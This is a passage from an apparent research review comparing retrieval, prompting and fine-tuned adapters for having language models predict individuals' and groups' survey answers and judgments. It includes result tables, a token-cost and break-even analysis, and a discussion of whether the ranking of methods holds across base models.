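The interview study tested retrieval only with GPT-4.1. *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of retrieval and personal adapters. Both methods used only the user's own data, so nothing could leak from one user to another. The base model was the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. Retrieval put four items from the user's history into the prompt.

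In three of the seven tasks, the model predicts which of two papers a researcher would cite, which of 15 tags a user would give a film, or how many stars a reviewer would award. In the other four, it writes a headline, a paper title, an email subject line or a paraphrased tweet in the user's style, and is scored on how many words its text shares with the user's own version. The table shows each method's best setting.

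| Task | No personal data | Adapter per user | Four retrieved items | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy, %) | 50.2 | 50.6 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Film tag (accuracy, %) | 35.9 | 36.0 | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Star rating (average error) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| News headline (word overlap, %) | 17.6 | 17.8 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| Paper title (word overlap, %) | 47.8 | 47.8 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Email subject (word overlap, %) | 33.5 | 34.3 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
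| Tweet (word overlap, %) | 44.9 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Compared with using no personal data, adapters improved performance by 1.07% on average, retrieval by 14.92%, and both together by 15.98%. Adding an adapter to retrieval therefore gained only about one percentage point, which hardly justifies the extra work.

The citation comparison is a little unfair to training. Researchers' histories contain papers but no record of citation choices, so Salemi and Zamani trained the adapters to write each researcher's abstracts from the titles. Unsurprisingly, this didn't teach a model whom the researcher cites, whereas four of the researcher's own titles in the prompt make the more closely related paper easy to spot. For film tagging, however, they trained the adapters on exactly the task in the test, and accuracy still rose by only 0.1 points.

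Lack of data is the likelier reason. The average user had between 16 items (tweets) and 205 (news articles), far fewer than the 1,375 answers per person in the interviews. In five of the seven tasks, adapters helped more often when the user had a longer history. Overall, retrieval helped less often with longer histories, perhaps because the right four items are harder to find among many. However, this analysis counted only whether each user's result got better or worse, not by how much, and left out users whose result stayed the same. It suggests that adapters catch up with retrieval as data accumulate, but doesn't show how much data they would need to overtake it.

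The adapters' largest gain in word overlap was on email subject lines, although the average user had only 56 emails. Salemi and Zamani attribute this to the emails coming from a private collection that Flan-T5 had probably never seen, while most of the other data were public. If they are right, an adapter would suit a doctor's unpublished decisions better than most of these tests suggest.

Li and colleagues used the interviews to test whether similar examples work better than random ones, a comparison missing from Adams and colleagues' work on moral questions. With GPT-4.1, the 100 most similar past answers gave a content score of 3.52 and a contradiction rate of 6.3%, compared with 3.38 and 6.9% for 100 random answers. Even ten similar answers beat 100 random ones on content, contradictions and personality. This makes sense for questions about someone's life, where an earlier answer may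 contain the fact being asked about, whereas a similar case in triage offers only an analogy.

### What to tell the model about a person

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, predicted how 500 members of a Dutch survey panel answered long-running questionnaires in 2023, on subjects such as health, work, religion and politics. They added personal information to the prompt in steps. The first prompt contained nothing about the person. The second had 34 background facts, such as age, income bracket and household type. The third added a summary, written by GPT-5.4, of the person's earlier answers to other surveys. The last two also included individual past answers, retrieved by shared words in one and by similar meaning in the other.

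The table shows how often each model gave exactly the person's answer, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' answers and the human answers to each question. Lower divergence is better, and Cohn and colleagues used the same measure for medics. Each cell lists results for GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in that order. Only GPT-5.4 was also tested without personal information.

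| Information in the prompt | Exact matches (%) | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8 | 0.530 |
| Background facts | 50.7 / 48.6 / 51.5 | 0.375 / 0.409 / 0.365 |
| Facts and summary | 52.1 / 49.7 / 52.8 | 0.338 / 0.370 / 0.339 |
| Facts, summary and word-based retrieval | 52.9 / 51.0 / 53.6 | 0.315 / 0.345 / 0.305 |
| Facts, summary and meaning-based retrieval | 53.1 / 51.0 / 53.4 | 0.306 / 0.338 / 0.301 |

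Retrieval raised exact matches by about one point for all three models, and the two kinds of retrieval worked equally well. Giving GPT-5.4 everything the researchers knew about a person raised its matches by only 5.3 points, but cut the distance from the human distribution by 42%.

Part of that fall may have little to do with information about individuals, because a model that receives the same prompt 500 times tends to repeat itself, while 500 different descriptions spread its answers out. Giving each persona somebody else's background would probably produce some of the same fall. Consistent with this, when Jia and colleagues separately clustered the real respondents and the personas by their answers, the two sets of clusters agreed no better than chance in nearly every setting. The personas were most accurate on questions that most people answer alike and for people with common answer patterns,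 so they were least useful for the questions and people where individual prediction would matter most.

How best to present a long history is less clear. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built models of 500 members of a German panel and tested them on 183 questions. When the full history was available, all three base models were more accurate with the raw questions and answers than with a narrative summary. More history helped, with diminishing returns. Prompting the models to think first made them better at ranking people on a question, for instance from least to most satisfied, but did not bring their answers closer to the correct values.

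Two studies with American survey data support condensing the history. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, replaced the raw answers of 100 people with three-part profiles covering each person's background, way of deciding and values. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points with GPT-5.4-nano and 1.2 with GPT-5.4-mini, mostly because of the part on values. The gain is fragile, since it came largely from one task about buying products and stayed significant for only one of the two models when every task counted equally.

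Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, extended work on that task, predicting whether a person would buy a product at a given price. Their program used 400 labelled decisions by 20 people to search for the past answers that mattered and a rule for using them. It kept seven survey questions, four about restraint in spending and three about a taste for unusual brands. For 30 new people and 20 new products, predictions using these seven answers and the rule were 62.3% accurate, against 57.3% using the complete survey history. When predictions were scored against the same people's answers in a later survey wave, accuracy was 62.6% and 55.8%, respectively. The larger GPT-5.4, given the complete history, was not detectably more accurate than the small model with seven answers.

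The two findings are compatible if accuracy depends on the relevant answers being both present and easy to find, since a general narrative can omit them and a complete transcript can surround them with irrelevant material. But 62% is a poor result for a yes-or-no question when people gave the same answer both times in 85% of cases.

A model can also predict survey answers accurately while having learned little about individuals. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe an earlier test by Peng and colleagues, which scored answers by how close they were to the person's own on the answer scale. Prompts with hundreds of past answers scored 0.748, those with 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and those with no personal information scored 0.734. The correlation between predicted and real differences among people was only about 0.2.

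### Groups: training on the whole distribution

Ravichandran and colleagues found that naming an income or education group in the prompt barely improved survey predictions. Training improves them much more. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on 22 American groups' answers to 3,229 Pew Research Center questions.

A training label here is a distribution, such as 30% "very likely", 45% "somewhat likely" and so on. For a group $g$ and a question $q$, training minimises

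$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{a} p_H(a \mid q, g)\, \log \frac{p_H(a \mid q, g)}{p_\theta(a \mid q, g)}$$

where $p_H$ is the share of the group that gave answer $a$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose, so a model can't do well by betting everything on the most popular one.

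The test measure is the Wasserstein distance, the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far they would move. On a four-option scale running from 0 to 1, moving 10% of the answers by one option gives a distance of 0.033. The table shows results first on about 500 other Pew questions, then on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

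| Base model | Group named in the prompt | With five retrieved examples | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 / 0.206 | 0.186 / 0.217 | 0.106 / 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 / 0.196 | 0.175 / 0.194 | 0.102 / 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 / 0.187 | 0.174 / 0.175 | 0.096 / 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 / 0.160 | 0.166 / 0.182 | 0.094 / 0.096 |

Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.178 and 0.208, so the prompted Llama 2 7B did only slightly better than that. Fine-tuning cut the distance by 32% to 42% compared with the better of the two prompts. The distance was still above the limit of about 0.03, which is what one would expect between two samples of real people from the same group.

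The retrieved examples were real questions with a real group's answer distribution, chosen for their similarity to the test question. They made all four models worse on the Pew questions. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because of the format. With examples, the models had to write out a distribution as structured text, whereas in the other two versions the researchers read the probabilities directly from the model. These were also base models, not trained to follow instructions, which made the task harder. A current chat model might do better with the same examples.

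A large part of the adapters' gain must come from learning about survey answers in general. The training data contained no age groups, yet for people aged 18 to 29 the adapted Llama 2 7B closed 55% of the gap between the prompted model and the limit, compared with an average of 47% for groups it had trained on. But some of the gain depends on the group. Real people's answers differ more the further apart they are in education. The adapted model's predictions followed this pattern, even for education levels missing from the training data, and the untrained model's did not.

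### A more realistic crowd can mean worse guesses about individuals

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues measured both levels in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025). Their data contain 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 American experiments. Each prompt describes a participant by facts such as age, race, ideology and income, and the model predicts that participant's answer. They trained on 170 experiments and tested on the other 40.

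In the table, the first number is closeness to the individual's answer in per cent, where 100 means every answer is exactly right. The second is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real distributions, where lower is better.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the participant's description | 70.3 / 0.219 | 72.9 / 0.205 | 72.9 / 0.174 |
| With five retrieved examples | 68.9 / 0.212 | 71.9 / 0.196 | 73.2 / 0.161 |
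| With a reasoning prompt | 69.8 / 0.174 | 72.7 / 0.166 | 73.1 / 0.169 |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 69.1 / 0.153 | 69.5 / 0.151 | – |
| Fine-tuned on answers with explanations | 67.5 / 0.165 | 67.6 / 0.164 | – |
| Direct preference optimisation | 72.6 / 0.185 | 74.0 / 0.181 | – |

Fine-tuning on answers gave the best distributions and made individual predictions worse. This is the conflict between matching 100 medics as a group and agreeing with any one of them, and on a numerical scale it can be large. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 7, a quarter of the people with a given description answer 3, half answer 4 and a quarter answer 5. A model that answers 4 for everyone misses by half a step on average, for a closeness of 91.7%, but its distribution is wrong because nobody gets a 3 or a 5. A model that reproduces the distribution perfectly, assigning the answers at random, misses by three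 quarters of a step, for a closeness of 87.5%. In general, if $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the distribution and $m$ is its median,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'| \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,|X - m|$$

so whenever the prompt leaves real uncertainty about a person, a faithful simulation can't beat the middle answer on closeness. The lower individual scores of the fine-tuned models don't show that they know less about people. As with majority votes on the kidney choices, taking the median of several samples should win back much of the loss, at the price of the realistic spread.

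Direct preference optimisation did the reverse, raising closeness by 2.3 points on Llama and 1.1 on Qwen but improving the distributions less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Kolluri and colleagues paired each participant's answer with a different answer somebody else gave to the same question, and trained the model to prefer the participant's own. They suggest that the pairs teach the model finer distinctions between people. A shift towards safe middle answers would also raise closeness, so the higher score could come from either.

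On both open models, the reasoning prompt achieved about 70% of fine-tuning's improvement in the distribution, with no training data and almost no loss in closeness. On GPT-4o it made little difference, and five retrieved examples did slightly better.

When the training data came from the same experiments as the test, fine-tuning no longer reduced accuracy. When Llama 3 8B was trained on some conditions of an experiment and predicted the answers under others, the distance fell from 0.219 to 0.077 and closeness rose from 71.0% to 74.2%. With the same conditions but new questions, the distance fell to 0.125 and closeness stayed at 71.7%. Data on the exact question therefore help much more than data on questions in general, and a survey researcher who wants to try a new treatment on an old question often has such data.

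The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking between groups of methods. Suh and colleagues tested *Modular Pluralism*, an earlier system in which several models, each trained on text from one community, pass comments to a larger model that gives the answer. It cut the error rate in predicting a group's most popular answer from 72.7% to 55.6%. But its predicted distribution of answers was at a distance of 0.285 from the real one, much farther than if it had given every answer equal probability.

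### Why a shared adapter suits groups better than people

In the survey study, a single adapter worked for all 22 groups and for groups that weren't in its training data. But an adapter shared by 1,000 interviewees did worse than no adapter on everything except multiple choice. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since the interview adapter was trained on 530,625 answers.

The prompts probably explain the difference. "A college graduate" or "a person aged 65 or over" is a description, and what a model learns about one such group carries over to others. A name doesn't describe the person, so whatever the adapter learns about one singer's childhood is useless for the next singer. It has to store 1,000 separate lives, and Li and colleagues think that these interfere with one another. The paired fine-tuning of Wang and colleagues resembles the group case, because each prompt states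 the preference. The prompts for the pooled kidney allocation adapters contained neither a name nor a description, so the adapters could learn only what most people prefer.

The labels also differ. A group's answer is an average over hundreds or thousands of people, which removes most of the noise in individual replies. A single person gives one answer per question and may change it next month. Researchers also can't easily collect more labels from one person. A doctor will label a few hundred cases at most, while a survey institute can add another thousand respondents.

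A shared adapter might still help with individuals if it learned to use a person's past answers, supplied in the prompt, instead of memorising the person. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe the largest effort in this direction, Centaur. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, recorded trial by trial. The model then predicted new participants' choices better than it had before fine-tuning. None of the studies above compares such an adapter with one trained on a single person.

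## What each method costs in labels and computing

Suh and colleagues trained one adapter for 22 survey groups, while Li and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of 100 people. The methods also differ in how many labels they need, how often they call the model and how much work it takes to add a new target.

| Case and method | Labelled examples | Model calls per decision | Training runs | What a new target requires |
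|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, target prompt | 0 | 1 | 0 | New paragraph and call |
| Triage, weighted voting | 0 | 10 | 0 | Two new paragraphs and ten calls, or nothing if only the level flips |
| Triage, DecisionFlow | 0 | 4 or more | 0 | New factor weights and scores |
| Moral questions, direct choice | 0 | 1 | 0 | New prompt and call |
| Moral questions, scoring | 296 scenarios | 1 per attribute, up to 6 | 0 | New distance calculation |
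| Insurance, case-based reasoning | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | New comparison, or new labels for a new attribute |
| Kidneys, pooled adapter | 3,960 | 1 | 1 | New labels and run |
| Kidneys, examples in the prompt | 20 per person | 1 | 0 | 20 new examples |
| Games, fine-tuning | 400 computed solutions | 1 | 1 per preference | New solutions and run |
| Interviews, answers in the prompt | 100 per person | 1 | 0 | 100 new answers |
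| Interviews, personal adapter | About 1,375 per person | 1 | 1 per person | New answers and run |
| Survey groups, shared adapter | 22 groups' answers to 3,229 questions | 1 | 1 | The new group's name |

Hu and colleagues focused on prompting because there was too little labelled triage data to train on. The zeros in the second column exclude any labels used to tune a prompt or DecisionFlow's cutoff.

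Weighted voting uses the same ten answers per case, five under the high prompt and five under the low prompt, whether the target is the high or low level of an attribute. Switching targets only reverses the signs of the votes, so someone who needs both levels doesn't have to run the model again.

### A formula for each method

Providers charge by the token. Let $x$ be the number of tokens in the case and its options, $d$ the number in the description of the target, and $y$ the number in the model's answer. A prompt may also contain $k$ examples of $e$ tokens each. The price per token is $p$ for input, $p_o$ for output and $p_t$ for training.

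There is also a lower price, $p_c$, for cached input. When many prompts begin with the same text, the provider can store its processing of that text and charge less for reusing it. Fixed examples get this lower price if they come before the new case, but retrieved examples mostly don't, because they change with every case.

| Method | Cost per decision |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | $p(x+d) + p_o y$ |
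| Reasoning prompt, $r$ tokens of reasoning | $p(x+d) + p_o (y+r)$ |
| Fixed examples, cached | $p x + p_c k e + p_o y$ |
| Retrieved examples | $p(x + ke) + p_o y$ |
| Self-consistency, $m$ samples | $m\,[\,p(x+d) + p_o y\,]$ |
| Weighted self-consistency, $m$ for and $m$ against | $2m\,[\,p(x+d) + p_o y\,]$ |
| Scoring on $A$ attributes | $A\,[\,p(x+ke) + p_o y\,]$, once for all targets |
| Fine-tuning, used for $n$ decisions | $p x + p_o y + T/n$ |
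| Case-based reasoning | No tokens |

$T$ is the cost of training. Together AI's *Pricing* gives the usual way of counting it. The customer pays for every token in the training set once per pass through the data, plus the tokens in any test runs along the way. For $N$ examples of $e$ tokens and $E$ passes, leaving out the test runs, that makes

$$T = p_t\, E\, N\, e$$

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. The first two columns come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* in autumn 2026 and include Qwen3-8B, which Li and colleagues fine-tuned. The third comes from OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*.

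| | Qwen3-8B | Inkling 2 Small | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.195 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Cached input | 0.039 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Output | 0.60 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Training | 0.44 | 1.50 | – |

Caching can make a prompt with 100 fixed answers cheaper than one with ten retrieved answers, depending on the model. In the interviews, a question and its answer average 99 words together, or roughly 130 tokens. With Qwen, 100 fixed answers from the cache cost $0.0005 per decision, twice as much as ten retrieved ones. With GPT-6.2 Sol, the fixed answers cost $0.0013 and the retrieved ones $0.0026. Retrieval may still be worth the money, since ten similar answers beat 100 random ones on most measures in the interview study.

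Written reasoning has become relatively expensive. On GPT-6.2 Sol, 300 tokens of reasoning cost as much as 30,000 tokens of cached input, enough for about 230 past answers. The choice of model can affect cost just as much. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, a twentieth of its price for Sol.

### When training pays for itself

Training costs money once and then shortens every prompt. It pays once the number of decisions exceeds

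$$n^* = \frac{T}{c_{\text{prompt}} - c_{\text{trained}}}$$

where the two $c$'s are the costs per decision with the long prompt and with the trained model.

Suppose first that both methods use the same labels. A prompted model reads all $N$ examples for every decision, while training goes through them $E$ times and never again. If the answers are equally long, $N$ and $e$ cancel:

$$n^* = \frac{p_t\, E\, N\, e}{p\, N\, e} = \frac{E\, p_t}{p}$$

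With Qwen and three training passes, the setup Li and colleagues used, training becomes cheaper than putting the examples in the prompt from the seventh decision if the prompt isn't cached, and from the 34th if it is. For Inkling 2 Small, the break-even points are 15 decisions without caching and 150 with it. The number of examples doesn't change these break-even points, as long as all the examples fit in the prompt.

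The trained model usually gets more data. Li and colleagues trained one of their personal adapters on about 1,375 answers in three passes, or about 536,000 tokens, which costs 24 cents at the Qwen price. The table compares this adapter with three prompts it might replace.

| Text that the adapter replaces | Tokens | Break-even, not cached | Break-even, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the target | 200 | 6,050 decisions | 30,250 decisions |
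| 10 past answers | 1,300 | 930 | 4,650 |
| 100 past answers | 13,000 | 93 | 465 |

A clinic that makes 20 such decisions a day and had been sending 100 answers each time would recover the cost of training in under a week without caching, or in a little over three weeks with it. If its prompt had contained only a short description, recovering the cost would take ten months without caching and about four years with it.

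Training costs only 24 cents, so small fees can change these figures a lot. Together AI charges at least $4 for most training jobs. At that price, and with Qwen's input prices unchanged, the break-even against 100 past answers rises from 93 decisions to about 1,580, or from 465 to 7,890 with caching. A team that trains ten versions to find a good one pays ten times as much for training. Training could also cost less. Huynh (2026) estimates in *Tinker Model Pricing*, a post on the cloud company Beam's blog, that the Thinking Machines service costs two to four times as much as the computing alone for small models.

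The formula also assumes that the two methods perform equally well. The personal adapters contradicted the interview record more often than the prompted model did, and using fewer tokens doesn't make up for that when factual accuracy matters.

### How caching and long prompts changed an older result

In 2022, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* reported that fine-tuning a small set of added parameters took about as much computation as having GPT-3 answer 20 questions with a prompt full of examples. Fine-tuning compared so well partly because GPT-3 was about 16 times as large as the fine-tuned model.

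GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens at once, which limited a prompt to a few dozen short examples. Several models on the Thinking Machines list can now read 256,000, enough for nearly 2,000 of the interview answers. But using that space means paying for far more tokens per decision, which favours training.

Caching favours prompting because it cuts the price of repeated text to a fifth for Qwen, a tenth for Inkling 2 Small and a twentieth for GPT-6.2 Sol. This raises the break-even point in the equal-labels formula by a factor of 5, 10 or 20. Fine-tuning is still cheaper in the long run if only token costs are counted, but the saving is often too small to justify the work.

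The caching discount depends on steady use. For GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store a prompt for 30 minutes and $5.00 to store it for 12 hours. If that charge replaces the normal input price for the first call, the 30-minute option saves money from the second call and the 12-hour option from the third. A ward that decides one case an hour would need the 12-hour option. For 12 decisions with 100 past answers in the prompt, the ward would pay an average of $0.0066 per decision, which is a quarter of the uncached price but five times the cached price without storage.

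### Many targets for the same questions

So far, each decision has had one target. The amount of labeling and computing each method requires is very different when the same case has to be decided for many people with different values. The moral questions are the extreme example, with 117,649 possible targets.

Answering all 336 questions directly for every target takes this many calls:

$$336 \times 117{,}649 = 39{,}530{,}064$$

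Scoring the answers on six attributes takes far fewer, and the scores serve every target:

$$336 \times 6 = 2{,}016$$

Based on a rough count of the tokens in the printed prompts, direct choice would cost about $2,500 at the Qwen prices, and scoring would cost less than a dollar. Adams and colleagues tested direct choice on only 60 random targets, which still took 20,160 calls, ten times the 2,016 that scoring needed for every target. Scoring would need at least twice as many calls if the model rated each answer separately instead of rating all the answers to a question together.

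But scoring is much slower for a single target. Adams and colleagues timed the methods on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, with every attribute in the target. The table gives average seconds per question, first for the moral questions and then for the assistant prompts.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice, one answer | 8.2 / 9.4 | 5.9 / 5.9 |
| Direct choice, five votes | 10.9 / 13.1 | 7.1 / 8.9 |
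| Scoring with examples, one sample | 131.0 / 137.9 | 64.0 / 138.2 |
| Scoring with examples, five samples | 221.4 / 379.8 | 142.1 / 330.8 |

With one sample, scoring took 11 to 23 times as long as direct choice. The five or six calls explain only part of the difference. Adams and colleagues also blame the longer prompts and the software that forces the model to write its scores in a fixed format, which slows generation considerably.

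Five votes, however, took only 20% to 51% longer than one answer, probably because the card can generate several answers to the same prompt at once. The call counts in the first table therefore overstate how long repeated sampling takes, though not how much it costs when a provider charges for every output token.

Writing text seems to take most of the time. Reward models, which output a single number, took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. Kaleido, which also produces scores that work for any target, took 10.9 seconds on the moral questions and 6.8 on the assistant prompts. Six to nine seconds is slow for models this small to write one sentence and a letter, so the absolute times would be much shorter on a well-tuned server.

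Scoring becomes faster than direct choice at between 11 and 38 targets, depending on the model, the questions and the number of samples. This threshold is the scoring time divided by the direct-choice time for one target. For all 117,649 targets, the small Llama would take about 12 hours to score the moral questions once, and more than ten years to answer them directly.

Few users have that many targets. A hospital with one policy gains nothing from reusable scores, because every new patient needs new scores. But a panel of 40 doctors could each get their own recommendation on a patient from one set of scores, and a doctor whose priorities changed could see the effect on past cases without another call to the model.

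### Labels usually cost more than computing

At the Qwen price, training all 100 personal adapters would cost about $24, and one pass over the 530,625 answers for the shared adapter would cost about $30. Preparing the data took far more work. Annotators checked around 32,000 interview records by hand and rejected about a quarter. Reviewers then checked all the work of any annotator whose accuracy was below 92%, and samples of everyone else's. If each record took only two minutes, the first check alone would have taken more than 1,000 hours.

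If someone has to be paid to make the labels, an adapter needs far more decisions to break even. Suppose a doctor labels one case every 30 seconds and an hour of the doctor's time costs $100. The 1,375 labels for an adapter then cost about $1,150 before training starts, while the 100 labels for a prompt cost $83. The savings from using the adapter have to cover that difference as well as the 24 cents. With examples as long as the interview answers, this would take some 420,000 decisions without caching, or 2.1 million with it.

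This calculation doesn't apply to a hospital that already has records of its decisions, or to labels that come from a formula. Lu and colleagues paid nobody to label their games, though they had to choose the formulas and solve 400 games for each. They describe prompting as the cheaper method, but argue that training a preference into a model avoids the need to write new instructions for each new setting. The preferences of their selfish and moral models carried over only partly to other games, so it is uncertain how much of that work training would save.

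When labels exist and the cases are already recorded as numbers, a small model like the decision tree that Dickerson and colleagues fitted needs neither a graphics card nor a payment for each decision.

### Storage, hosting and growing prompts

An adapter is much smaller than its base model but much larger than the text it was trained on. The software company Weights & Biases says that 5 gigabytes hold roughly 30 adapters, or about 170 megabytes each. The 1,375 answers used to train a personal adapter take up less than one megabyte. At ten cents per gigabyte per month, storing adapters for 1,000 people would cost about $17 a month, which would add up to the cost of training them after 14 months.

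Running the adapter can cost much more than storing it. Together AI hosts tuned models on dedicated hardware and charges by the minute until the customer switches it off, even if the model makes no decisions. At $2 an hour, for example, a month would cost $1,440. Dropping 100 uncached answers from the prompt saves $0.0025 per decision, so the model would have to make about 570,000 decisions a month to recover the hosting cost. Thinking Machines offers hosting with payment per token, but it is still in beta and covers only the company's own Inkling models. The cost per person falls if many people's adapters share one server.

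Adapters also stop working when their base model becomes unavailable. In June 2026, Thinking Machines retired Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B, among others. Because those models are open, a user with a copy of the adapter can run it elsewhere, which isn't possible with a closed model. OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers, and it keeps tuned models running only until it deprecates their base models. Its training price list includes only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both marked as deprecated. A user can move a prompt and its examples to a new model in minutes, but should test them again.

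Prompts take more computing if they keep growing. A 14-question survey by Dickerson and colleagues kept earlier questions in the conversation, so the last prompt contained all 14 questions instead of one. Over the whole survey, the model processed the equivalent of $1 + 2 + \dots + 14 = 105$ questions, 7.5 times as many as in separate conversations. Caching reduces the price of the repeated text.

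## Does the order hold across model families and sizes?

When a provider retires a base model, users have to move their method to another model or another host. For those who change models, an old comparison of methods is still useful only if the methods rank in the same order on the new model. Whether the order holds is a separate question from whether a larger model scores higher or gains more from a particular method.

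The two Llama 2 models in Hu and colleagues' triage study show the difference. The larger model scored higher, while the smaller one gained more from weighted voting. But voting beat plain prompting on both, so the order stayed the same. If $s(m, M)$ is the score of method $m$ on base model $M$, the order of two methods reverses only when

$$s(m_1, M) - s(m_2, M)$$

changes sign from one base model to another.

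### The order in each case

The table covers the main comparisons that used more than one base model. ">" means "scored higher than", and the year is that of the newest base model. The table omits the interviews and the economic games because Li and colleagues fine-tuned only Qwen3-8B and Lu and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-4o.

| Case | Base models | Usual order | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
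| Triage, original 62 scenarios | 4 (2023) | Weighted voting > target prompt > no target | All three tie on Falcon |
| Same scenarios, newer models | 4 (2024) | Kaleido > target prompt > no target | None |
| Triage, 200 scenarios | 5 (2024) | DecisionFlow > voting > reasoning prompt > direct answer | Last three tie on GPT-4, first three nearly tie on Llama |
| Farming and stocks, averaged | 5 (2024) | DecisionFlow > all others | The others change places |
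| Moral questions and assistant prompts | 3 (2024) | Scoring > direct choice | None |
| Health insurance | 2 (2025) | Case-based reasoning ties with weighted voting | None |
| Kidneys, pooled choices | 4 (2025) | Decision tree > adapter > no target | Tree and adapter tie on Qwen3 |
| Kidneys, one person's forced choices | 8 (2025) | None | Examples help four models and hurt four |
| Survey groups | 4 (2024) | Adapter > group's name > retrieved examples | Last two swap for two models on the second survey |
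| Dutch survey panel | 3 (2026) | Retrieved answers > summary > background facts | None |
| Opposed preferences, multiple choice | 3 (2024) | Paired fine-tuning > ordinary fine-tuning > description | Last two swap on Qwen2.5 7B |
| Social science experiments, distributions | 3 (2024) | Fine-tuning > reasoning prompt > retrieved examples > plain prompt | Examples beat reasoning on GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned |

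A method that comes first on one base model usually comes first on the others, but the order of the remaining methods is less stable. *DeLLMa* varies most, on the farming and stock problems. It averaged 66% on GPT-4, more than twice the score of any simple prompt, but 35% on GPT-4o, slightly below a direct answer. Chen and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the original *DeLLMa* paper, so a different implementation, or prompts that suited GPT-4, may explain the drop as much as the change of model does.

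In five of the twelve rows, the winner is the method that the study introduced, which is also a reason to discount the stable first places. Researchers have more reason to adjust their own method than its rivals, and they seldom publish a new method that loses. The base models within a row also answered the same questions, so they are not independent tests.

### An adapter that helped one model and harmed another

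Fine-tuning does well in the table, but it does not help every model. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) studies how people and models judge the division of a treasure. Each participant plays one of four pirates who share ten items. Participants are told what each item is worth to them and which items they received, then answer either whether their share is acceptable or whether they would rather swap with another pirate. The human data come from 150 people who answered ten questions each.

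Han and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on these answers for Phi-4-14B and Gemma-3-27B. Phi improved on the questions about acceptable shares, mainly by giving the most common human answer whether or not the division was fair. Gemma's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%.

In the kidney study, which shares two authors with this one, adapters helped all four base models. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. The kidney adapters were trained on 3,960 choices of a single kind, while the treasure data contain 1,500 answers spread over five versions of the task. Han and colleagues also blame the small dataset. With so little data, the effect of training seems to depend heavily on which model is trained.

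### Larger models do not reliably score higher

Han and colleagues also compared models without fine-tuning. Phi-4-14B agreed with the individual human answer 67.4% of the time, ahead of GPT-5.6-Terra at 60.9% and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 at 55.1%. The margin of error is about ±2.5 points.

The stronger models did worse because they applied a stricter standard. In the comparison of question wordings, people found their share acceptable 73% of the time, compared with 63% for Phi and 30% for GPT-5.6-Terra. The most advanced models accepted nearly every division in which no one else's share looked better to them and rejected most of the others, which people were more willing to accept. But the prompts didn't describe what people accept, so these results reflect the models' default preferences. A large model might match people well if its prompt included that description.

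A model's family can matter more than its size. With weighted voting, the three 7-billion-parameter models in the original triage study differed by up to 39 points, while going from the smaller Llama 2 to the larger one added 10. Hu and colleagues considered whether training on human ratings made the difference, since the Llama 2 models had it and Falcon did not. But Mistral did well without it, so they could only guess that other details of training were responsible.

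Model size also made little difference to the kidney adapters. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored 3 points higher than the 4-billion one on forced choices and 1 point lower when people could flip a coin. In Adams and colleagues' tests, using a much larger Llama improved results on the assistant prompts but hardly at all on the moral questions.

### Which models gain more depends on the method

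Larger models seem to gain more from a description of the target. In the original triage study, the target prompt helped the larger Llama 2 almost three times as much as the smaller one. That makes sense, because a model has to understand the description and follow it instead of its own default.

Training often helps larger models less. On the Pew survey questions, an adapter cut the distance from the real answers by 39% for Llama 2 7B and 32% for Llama 3 70B, compared with naming the group in the prompt. The larger model had less to correct. This is a tendency at most, because the small and large Gemma models both gained 15 to 16 points on the kidney data.

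### The same methods in a different order

The order can change with the task, although it did not change with the model. On triage, Ravichandran and colleagues found that Kaleido outperformed all four prompted models. On the moral questions, Adams and colleagues found that Kaleido and prompting performed about the same.

This is probably because the moral questions required accurate scores, while triage required only a correct ranking of the options. The prompted model cannot be the cause, because both studies used the same version of Mistral 7B. Kaleido's size is also an unlikely cause, because the L and XXL versions both led on triage, and the moral questions used XL, which lies between them.

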